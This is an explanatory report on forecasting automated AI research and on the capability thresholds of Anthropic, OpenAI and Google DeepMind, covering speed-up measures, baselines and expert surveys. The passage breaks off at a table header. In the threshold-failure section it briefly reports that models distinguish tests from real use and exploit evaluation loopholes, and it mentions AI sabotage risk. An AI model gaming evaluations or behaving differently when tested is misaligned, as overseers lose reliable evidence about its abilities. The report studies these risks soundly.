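# Forecasting Automated AI Research and Setting a Capability Threshold That Stays Meaningful

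## What is automated AI research, and how can a threshold for it lose its meaning?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the engineering and scientific work that improves AI systems. The automation can be partial, as when a model writes the code for an experiment that a person designed, or full, with no people involved. AI companies and lawmakers have begun to set capability thresholds for this automation, which are stated levels of AI ability, or of its effect, at which specified safeguards or duties begin to apply. Setting a threshold also involves forecasting, because the rule must be in force and the measurement ready before the capability arrives.

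### What AI researchers do

Most AI research runs in a loop. A researcher has an idea, for example that a language model would get better at mathematics if its training data included more worked proofs. Someone writes code to train two small models, one with the extra proofs and one without, starts the runs, makes sure they don't crash, and compares the scores. Someone then has to judge whether the gain is real, whether it would hold in a far larger model, and whether finding out is worth the computing time.

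*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides these tasks between two jobs. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments running, and build datasets and simulated environments for training. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing time.

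AI has moved into the engineering half first. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But in August 2026, AI completed only 26% of research and development work with just high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Both numbers describe automation at the same company, three months apart, and a rule worded only as "when AI automates AI research" would not specify which one counts.

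### The ladder of milestones

Forecasters and companies have therefore named points along the way. The lowest is the coding assistant, which writes or repairs code on request while a person decides what to build and checks the result. Above it is the "research intern", a label from OpenAI's public goals. An intern ordinarily carries out research that somebody else chose. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met this goal, and its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

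The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has defined the higher levels of automation more exactly. Its Automated Coder is the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the technical version, from the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a leading AI project of today loses all its human coders and gives the AI 5% of its computing power. The system qualifies if the work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, whether or not the system has good ideas.

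The Superhuman AI Researcher is the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI. The AI must be an Automated Coder and must also have "research taste", meaning skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Its research taste must match that of a staff of human researchers who were all as good as the project's best one.

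Forecasts of different milestones can't be compared directly. One person who expects the Automated Coder in 2029 and another who expects the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2033 may agree about everything. Forecasters also change their own milestones. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, earlier work by the same group, forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, which had to do coding tasks at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer. The Automated Coder is a lower bar, so a reader who compares the old headline date with the new one will underestimate how much later the group now expects coding automation to come. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, forecasts a different milestone, the automation of 99% of the work. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, two wordings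 of what sounds like one milestone produced medians almost seventy years apart.

### Measuring a speed-up

People use "speed-up" for two different quantities. Labour uplift is how many times more research work people get done with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in some earlier period.

Suppose a project needs four days of human work and six days of waiting for experiments to finish on a fixed stock of chips. If AI lets people do their four days of work in one, labour uplift is 4, but the project still takes seven days instead of ten, which is only about 1.4 times faster. Even a labour uplift of a million would leave the six days of waiting. Real research is less rigid, since people with spare time can design experiments that use less computing power. But computing power still limits progress, because researchers without it can't find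 out which of their ideas work (Tadepalli, 2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*). How much labour uplift it takes to double the overall pace is in dispute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5, and Anthropic gives a far higher figure.

A common measure of AI progress, which can be used to track acceleration, is effective compute. It combines the computing power used in training with gains in the efficiency of algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, defines the gain between an older and a newer model as how many times more computing power than the older model used it would have taken to match the newer model with the older model's algorithms. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms need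 half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. It is hard to judge whether two models' results are the same, because no single benchmark compares models that are very far apart in ability, so METR left that judgement to a hypothetical panel of experts.

Time horizon is more concrete. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. For METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers took the time that skilled people need for each task, gave the tasks to models, and fitted a logistic curve to the results. In simple form, the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t is

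P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter: solving for t gives h × 0.25^(1/b), a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1. A horizon quoted without its success rate is therefore close to useless. (The clock is also the human's. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish in minutes.)

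Finally, acceleration is measured against a baseline period, the past years whose rate of progress counts as "normal", and the choice of baseline can determine whether a threshold is met. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. That increase would have nearly met a threshold of "twice the normal pace" with a 2022–2023 baseline. With a baseline from after the jump, meeting the same threshold would require progress at nearly four times the 2022–2023 pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities now advance at roughly twice their earlier rate (the range is 1.3 to 3). The baseline for that estimate runs from March 2024 to October 2025, mostly after the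 jump.

### Why it matters, and how far experts disagree

The concern is a feedback loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds still better systems. Chan and colleagues describe the extreme case as an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress happen in months or less. People would have less time to notice and fix problems, and fewer of them would understand how the newest systems came about. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the paper, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

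Several frictions slow this loop. Easy discoveries run out, experiments need chips and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months no matter how skilled its designers are. Economists use one number, r, the returns to research effort, to describe how the loop compares with the exhaustion of easy ideas. Once automation is complete, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields, based on limited data. If those values held and no other bottleneck appeared, which is far from certain, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

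At the CSET workshop, participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress with an early plateau. Toner and colleagues found that they often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation unfolds:

- In an explosion, AI raises research productivity by perhaps 20% at first, then tenfold, then a hundredfold, and bottlenecks give way because everything is moving faster.
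- In a fizzle, the same loop starts, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next one.
- Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the parts of a process that nobody can speed up end up setting the pace. AI might do all the coding while people still had to think up the research programmes.
- In an "expanding pie", progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

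Evidence does little to settle this, because each side can explain away what the other cites. Models in 2025 struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, which a sceptic could take as a sign of limited general intelligence and an optimist about AI progress could blame on the software tools around the model. When AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, the optimist sees an accelerating feedback loop. The sceptic replies that those tasks had clear instructions and were easy to grade, so fast progress only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. The doubling that METR has since estimated at Anthropic counts against the view that automation would stall at small gains, but it doesn't rule out a later plateau. Workshop participants still broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and warrants preparation now.

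Forecasters disagree just as much about the consequences. In METR's 2025 pilot, eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (generalists who were highly accurate in past tournaments) estimated the chances of extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Telling both groups to assume a threefold acceleration did not close the gap. With so few participants, the exact figures deserve little weight.

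### How an if-then rule works

Most thresholds are part of an if-then commitment, which requires the developer to have certain protections in place if AI reaches a certain level. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most such efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law.

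A hypothetical statute might require developers to secure their models against theft by a foreign intelligence service (the safeguard) once AI progress runs at twice its 2018–2024 average (the threshold). An outside evaluator measures the rate of progress every quarter (the test), and the duty takes effect in January 2028 (the effect date). If such security takes eighteen months to build (the lead time), someone has to foresee that progress will cross the threshold eighteen months before it does. For a crossing in mid-2029, the warning has to arrive by the start of 2028. If the crossing comes in mid-2027, the statute doesn't help, because the duty is not yet in effect.

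The warning has to come from a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before AI crosses the threshold. Toner and colleagues suggest benchmarks, since a model has an ability before a company reorganises its work around it. Hiring and spending patterns tend to change later. But they knew of no benchmarks for the two hardest kinds of research work, coming up with ideas and setting strategy. Progress on those may become visible only shortly before full automation.

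### What a forecast has to state

Choosing an effect date means reading forecasts, and a good forecast is a probability distribution: a spread of probability over possible dates. The median is the date with half the probability on either side. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, for example, gave mid-2032 as a median for full coding automation in December 2025, with a 10% chance that it would come before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. A lawmaker who read only the median would miss the one-in-ten chance of having about eighteen months. ("Median" can also mean the middle answer in a group of forecasters, as in the METR pilot.)

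Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

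No one can score a forecast without resolution criteria, the terms that fix in advance what counts as "yes". The METR pilot asked whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That wording specifies a quantity, a baseline and a deadline, but METR still saw signs that some participants had read it differently. A capability threshold needs at least as much precision, since the people arguing over its meaning will have money at stake.

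### Four ways a threshold fails

AI may cross the threshold before the duties attached to it bind anyone, or before anyone notices, which has much the same effect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

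A threshold can also lose its meaning when every new model gets top marks on the tests for it, because the tests then can't distinguish a model just short of the threshold from one far beyond it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from about 20% on a benchmark of reproducing research results in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later, and the company's Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper end of the time horizons that METR could measure. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Companies then fall back on softer evidence such as staff surveys. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that the survey in it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Outsiders may not see the better evidence, since Anthropic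 redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A threshold can also lose its meaning if its wording changes as models get close to it. A company that adopts a voluntary threshold usually writes it, runs the test and keeps the right to revise both. A revision can leave the headline number unchanged but replace a measure of what models can do with a measure of how fast the company is progressing, or add a condition about causes. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires both a doubled pace of progress and a plausible link to AI automation. This leaves room to argue about the link after the pace has doubled. Some revisions are improvements, and a threshold that depends on a saturated test should change.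 But when a revision comes just before the threshold would be crossed, outsiders have trouble telling whether it fixes the threshold or weakens it.

The last failure can happen without any change to the rule's wording. Suppose a rule triggers when progress is twice as fast as in the previous year, and progress speeds up by 40% annually. The ratio is 1.4 every year, so the rule never triggers. After five years, progress is more than five times as fast as at the start, well past the doubling that worried the drafters. With a fixed baseline, the rule would have triggered in the third year. But if the drafters choose baseline years from the wrong side of a jump like the one in April 2024, the threshold shifts by a factor of almost two.

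## Where have AI companies drawn the line?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds for automated AI research. All three test whether AI could replace their researchers and whether it has sped up progress. But Anthropic's threshold requires the pace of progress to double, while OpenAI's highest level requires a fivefold speed-up. The companies also measure the speed-up against different years and have made different commitments for when a threshold is crossed.

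### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the company has revised eight times since September 2023. In October 2024, version 2.0 added an AI research threshold for systems that could "significantly advance AI development". Anthropic said it added the threshold because AI might advance faster than the company could evaluate the risks, and because a model that can speed up AI research may soon do the same for other fields. In the same revision, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and dropped a sixfold testing margin, planning instead to argue that its models were still far enough from the threshold.

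In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. The lower was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the upper was the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", roughly the growth of effective compute. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later the company rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0.

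Anthropic's current policy has no entry-level threshold. The closest is a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later. Anthropic concedes that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties may be sensible, but it hasn't added any for automated research.

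Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described the remaining threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or doubling the productivity of researchers (a twofold labour uplift). In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic chose the first meaning. That is a much higher bar than the second if Redwood Research is right that doubling the pace of progress takes roughly a fivefold labour uplift. On its updates page, Anthropic called the edit a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes".

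### What counts as a crossing in version 3.4

Under Anthropic's current text, in force since July 8, 2026, its models can cross the threshold in two ways. One is if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of 5. If its research staff cost $500 million a year, models able to do all their work for $2.5 billion a year would qualify. The test is what the models could do, so they can meet it before any staff are replaced.

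The other route, "dramatic acceleration", has two conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automation, rather than from more staff, more computing power or general productivity, so that a continuing trend would probably bring further acceleration. Because the first condition includes "expect", Anthropic can declare the threshold crossed based on a forecast, which can give more lead time.

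Doubling the rate of progress is a bigger step than it sounds, because the gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Twice that rate means fitting two such years into one, and 9 × 9 is 81. (An 18-fold gain, which looks like double, would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate, since ln 18 / ln 9 ≈ 1.3.)

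The same example shows how much AI would have to contribute. Suppose computing power keeps growing threefold a year, because AI researchers can't quickly build chip factories. Algorithmic efficiency then has to improve 27-fold in a year for the total gain to reach 81-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the pace of algorithmic progress must triple for the pace of overall progress to double. A company that only doubled its pace of algorithmic progress would get a 27-fold total gain, which is 1.5 times the normal rate and below the threshold.

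Anthropic's threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as each of two baselines. One is the rate the company would expect now without significant AI contributions to research. The other is the fastest rate it has observed without such contributions over at least three model generations.

The two baselines settle a case that Anthropic addressed in version 3.4. Suppose effective compute used to grow 9-fold a year, but easy discoveries have run out and it would now grow only 3-fold without AI. AI tools bring it back up to 9-fold. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would have happened without it, yet progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, which is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace. If the slowdown keeps cancelling AI's contribution, that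 acceleration may not happen.

That is a fair argument about pace, but it leaves out the company's dependence on AI. In the example, half of the pace comes from AI, and the company's staff may understand much less about how new models are developed than when they did the work themselves. The separate sabotage threshold covers part of this risk because it depends on reliance and access, regardless of the pace of progress.

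### Who decides at Anthropic, and what follows

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final say on its risk reports, which discuss whether its models have crossed a threshold. They share the reports with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve a report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway.

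Crossing the threshold triggers less than one might expect. Before version 3.0, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, regular alignment assessments, and comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems search for problems. Anthropic didn't wait for a crossing to start the security projects, which it had already launched by April 2026.

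The industry recommendations are much tougher. Under them, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its own chief executive could not get around the internal rules. Anthropic declines to promise this unilaterally. It commits to delaying development if its safeguards fall short and it has either clear evidence that it is well ahead or strong evidence that every competitor at the same level has strong safety measures. Otherwise, the firmest new duty is to get at least one outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. The reviewer comments publicly but doesn't make the determination.

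### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is High if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research ...", measured against those researchers' 2024 baseline. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is producing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks for a generation in 2024.

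At its High threshold, OpenAI requires strong security controls and nothing else specific to self-improvement. At Critical, it is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes.

OpenAI has already applied the Critical level once, in cybersecurity, where the framework prescribes the same halt. On August 7, 2026, it determined that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was part of the reason. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to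 Astra* on September 1 and released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. Judging by this case, a Critical rating could mean a slowdown of some weeks rather than a long stop, although OpenAI might well treat self-improvement differently.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, judges whether a model has reached a level and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It has to confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change won't meaningfully raise overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

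OpenAI was still using this April 2025 framework in September 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements, but it described the older framework as the foundation. In August, it announced that it would revise the older framework.

### Why Astra is not rated High

In its first ratings under the framework, OpenAI placed o3 and o4-mini below High in every category. Seventeen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity but still below High in self-improvement. The company's smaller GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, are also below High in self-improvement.

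OpenAI based the Astra rating on five kinds of task. In one, Astra had to track down 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. Experienced researchers had taken hours or days to fix these bugs. Astra scored 78%, clearly better than the previous model but below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. The other tasks were writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's hardware, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving existing open models, and entering machine-learning competitions. Astra did well at speeding up the small model's training, but OpenAI cautioned that this doesn't show it could design and run training at full scale.

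Five days after the system card came out, Kahn reported another OpenAI figure, that its agents do three days of work for each day its human researchers do. By volume, that is more than one assistant per researcher. The figure and the rating can both be right, since three days of routine agent work may be worth less than one day of a good engineer's work. But OpenAI defines High by the effect on its whole research staff, while its published tests measure whether a model can complete set tasks. Good scores on bug-fixing don't show how much more research the company gets done than it did in 2024.

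### Does OpenAI's lagging indicator come too late?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on the Critical level, estimates that about three years' worth of progress would accumulate before the lagging indicator was triggered. The amount depends on how long "several months" is. At five times the 2024 pace, six months would bring 30 months of progress, or about six model generations at four weeks each, while three months would bring 15 months of progress. Reaching three years' worth would take a little over seven months, so the essay's estimate is on the high side if the count starts when the pace reaches fivefold.

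But progress is unlikely to jump from normal speed to five times normal speed overnight. If the pace rises steadily from one to five times normal over a year, it averages three, so that year produces three years' worth of progress before the several months at full speed begin. Six months at full speed add another two and a half years' worth, for a total of five and a half in eighteen months. That is four years' worth more than the normal pace would have produced. The objection therefore holds, and the essay's figure is too low if the speed-up is gradual. In Anthropic's example, the threshold is an 81-fold yearly gain, and five times the normal pace would be a yearly gain of about 59,000-fold.

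OpenAI's framework partly addresses this. The leading indicator is meant to be met before the lagging one, and the framework requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach Critical capability". A good forecast could bring those safeguards forward by years of progress. But OpenAI describes the leading indicator in a single phrase and names no test for it. The lagging indicator has the same problem because, as the essay points out, the framework doesn't define a generational improvement or provide a way to establish that two steps between models are equivalent.

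The essay also objects that OpenAI certifies itself. In the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator. OpenAI also reports no outside test of self-improvement in the Astra card, though SecureBio tested the model's biological abilities and Irregular tested its hacking abilities.

The essay's alternative is to halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. This threshold would be easier to check than "superhuman" and would probably be reached sooner. It would also need new tests, since Claude Mythos Preview has already reached the top of the range METR could measure.

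### Google DeepMind's two levels

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at roughly the same total cost as the team. Google's cost limit is thus much stricter than that of Anthropic, which would count models up to five times as expensive as its staff.

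Google DeepMind's February 2025 version described the acceleration level more exactly, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The later wording doesn't specify a multiple or a baseline period, and it applies only after the acceleration has happened. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported that the model had reached neither level.

### What the baselines do over time

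OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, calls for common measurements across the industry. A side-by-side comparison shows that none exist yet for automated research.

| Threshold | What counts | Baseline | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers | Current staff, at up to five times the cost | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company safety plans; outside review of heavily redacted reports; delay only in some competitive situations |
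| Anthropic, acceleration | Capabilities improve twice as fast, plausibly because of automation | Expected rate without AI and fastest past rate without it | Same | Same |
| OpenAI, High | Impact of a strong engineering assistant for every researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Strong security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research agent, or model generations in a fifth of the time for several months | For the speed-up, the pace of 2024 | Same | Halt until OpenAI specifies sufficient safeguards |
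| Google DeepMind, acceleration (2025) | AI use has made progress substantially faster | "Historical rates" | The company | Stronger security; safety review |
| Google DeepMind, automation (2025) | AI could do the work of any team improving algorithms | Teams at Google, at about equal cost | The company | Stronger security; safety review |

OpenAI's baseline is fixed at the 2024 pace, so five times that pace will mean the same in 2029 as it does today, and acceleration counts even if it is gradual. But the evidence of what the 2024 pace was will get weaker. By 2029 few researchers will remember how they worked in 2024, many of that year's benchmarks will be useless, and someone will have to decide whether a new model is as big a step as o3 was.

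Anthropic's acceleration line can move, and mostly in one direction. Because progress has to be double both baselines, it has to be double whichever is higher:

required rate = 2 × max(c, h)

where c is the rate the company would expect without AI, and h is the fastest sustained rate it has seen without AI. If ideas get harder to find and c falls, the line stays at 2h. If Anthropic buys chips faster and c rises above h, the line rises as well. With h at 1 and c at 1.5, progress would have to reach three times its historical best. Estimating c also becomes more speculative every year, because no leading developer is still doing research without AI for comparison.

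The value of h depends on when AI contributions became "significant". If Anthropic chooses a date before the jump of April 2024, h excludes the faster progress that followed, while a date in 2025 may include that progress and raise the threshold. The 2018–2024 baseline in version 3.0 left less room for this judgement. It probably also made the threshold easier to reach, because the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic would probably be a larger increase if measured against those years.

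A baseline made of people also moves, but less obviously. As AI takes over coding and routine experiments, researchers shift to the work it still does badly. "Our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" in 2028 may therefore have jobs that consist mostly of what models can't do. A model that could have replaced the whole 2024 staff might not be able to replace them. OpenAI's High level avoids this by comparing researchers with their 2024 selves. Google DeepMind's "historical rates" could be fixed or moving, depending on which years the company picks.

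## When do AI researchers expect their own work to be automated?

Whether any of these thresholds can work in time depends on when AI can do AI research. Katja Grace and colleagues have asked AI researchers versions of that question since 2016. The researchers typically expected it to take several decades, though their predicted dates moved much closer in 2023. People at AI companies tend to expect it far sooner.

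### Three waves of one survey

AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group where Grace works, has run the largest surveys of this kind. All three waves went to people who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues, and most questions stayed the same. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first wave, sent in 2016 to 1,634 authors from two conferences. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) covers the second, sent to about 4,271 authors from the same conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the third, run in October 2023, which added four more venues and offered $50 for taking part.

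The surveys define human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" is reached when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The surveys gave each definition to a different group of respondents.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
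|---|---|---|---|
| Answers (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Every task: 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task: 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation: 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation: 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved by one year. It then moved by thirteen years in about fourteen months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Surveying more venues in 2023 doesn't seem to explain this, because that year's respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest.

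The forecast dates haven't always moved earlier. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019 and found that their combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The 10% dates were also slightly later in 2023 than in 2016. So the surveys gave little warning of the language-model boom, and the large shift came after the new systems were public.

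Low response rates are a smaller problem than they look. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond. However, citation counts had no significant effect on forecasts of when machines would master every task. Where respondents had studied mattered more. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to reach that point 44 years earlier than those from North America did.

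The 2023 wave is now three years old. In early 2026, the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still treated it as the most recent large survey.

### The job of AI researcher

People who got the occupations version also estimated when four jobs would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. In 2016, the median estimate for AI researcher was 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 years in Asia and 124 years in North America, which correspond to dates from 2096 to 2140. The medians for surgeon ranged from 31 to 46 years.

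These answers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. AI research is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply by 2061, they could also do AI research by then. Respondents from Asia even expected the job of AI researcher to be automated about five years after all occupations, which is impossible because AI researcher is one of those occupations. Small samples might explain a gap of five years, but not one of several decades.

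AI Impacts reported that respondents in 2023 expected the job of AI researcher to be automated 25 years earlier than respondents in 2022 had. But they still tended to think that work like theirs would be automated late. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare got 56 and management 49.

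Respondents to the same survey gave much earlier dates for individual research tasks. They estimated a 50% chance that AI could download and fine-tune an open language model by itself by 2028, replicate a published machine-learning study by 2035, and carry out a new study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference by 2042. The replication date already looks too late, because models have saturated the benchmark Anthropic cites for reproducing research results, although that benchmark differs from the task in the survey.

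### How the wording moves the date

Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities version). The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and, depending on the question, 40 or 50 years (the fixed-years version). A consistent person would give the same forecast either way, but in 2023 the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance on AI being able to do every task within 17 years, and the fixed-years group within 34. Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the wording must account for nearly all of the difference. They don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight both equally.

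Whether the question asks about tasks or occupations has an even larger effect, 69 years in the 2023 wave. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain it. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those who got the occupations question had first worked through particular jobs, which may have brought more obstacles to mind. Some may also have thought about when employers would replace people, although the instructions were "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues' report, mostly drafted by language models and checked by RAND staff, makes this mistake when it describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment. Survey respondents could have misread the question in the same way.

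The two effects can add up. In the 2023 data, the median respondent to one version of the survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task within 20 years. The median respondent to another version gave only a 10% chance that machines could do every occupation within 50 years. Someone could therefore support either an early or a late date for a threshold by accurately citing what AI researchers said.

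### How fitting and pooling move the date

No respondent said "2047". That date comes from a calculation, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, took apart. Each person gives three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's points. They then average the curves:

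F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

where Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i's curve gives to the milestone by year t. The published 50% date is the year in which F(t) reaches one half.

The fitting step distorts some individual answers but has little effect on the combined result. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points, and sometimes it misses one badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly, and the combined result hardly changed because most of the original fits were acceptable.

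How the forecasts are pooled makes more difference. Suppose five researchers give a milestone a 2%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 60% chance of arriving by some year. The mean is about 22% and the median is 5%. Respondents to the real survey disagree about this much, so the mean gives a higher chance of early arrival than the median. For late dates, the mean gives a lower chance than the median, because a few people who think the milestone is centuries away pull the mean down.

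Adamczewski uses the median, though he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He also combines the tasks and occupations answers with equal weight. He found that of seven papers that cited either of the survey's dates for human-level AI, six gave only the earlier one, for tasks. His changes produce quite different dates from the same 2023 answers:

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
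|---|---|---|---|
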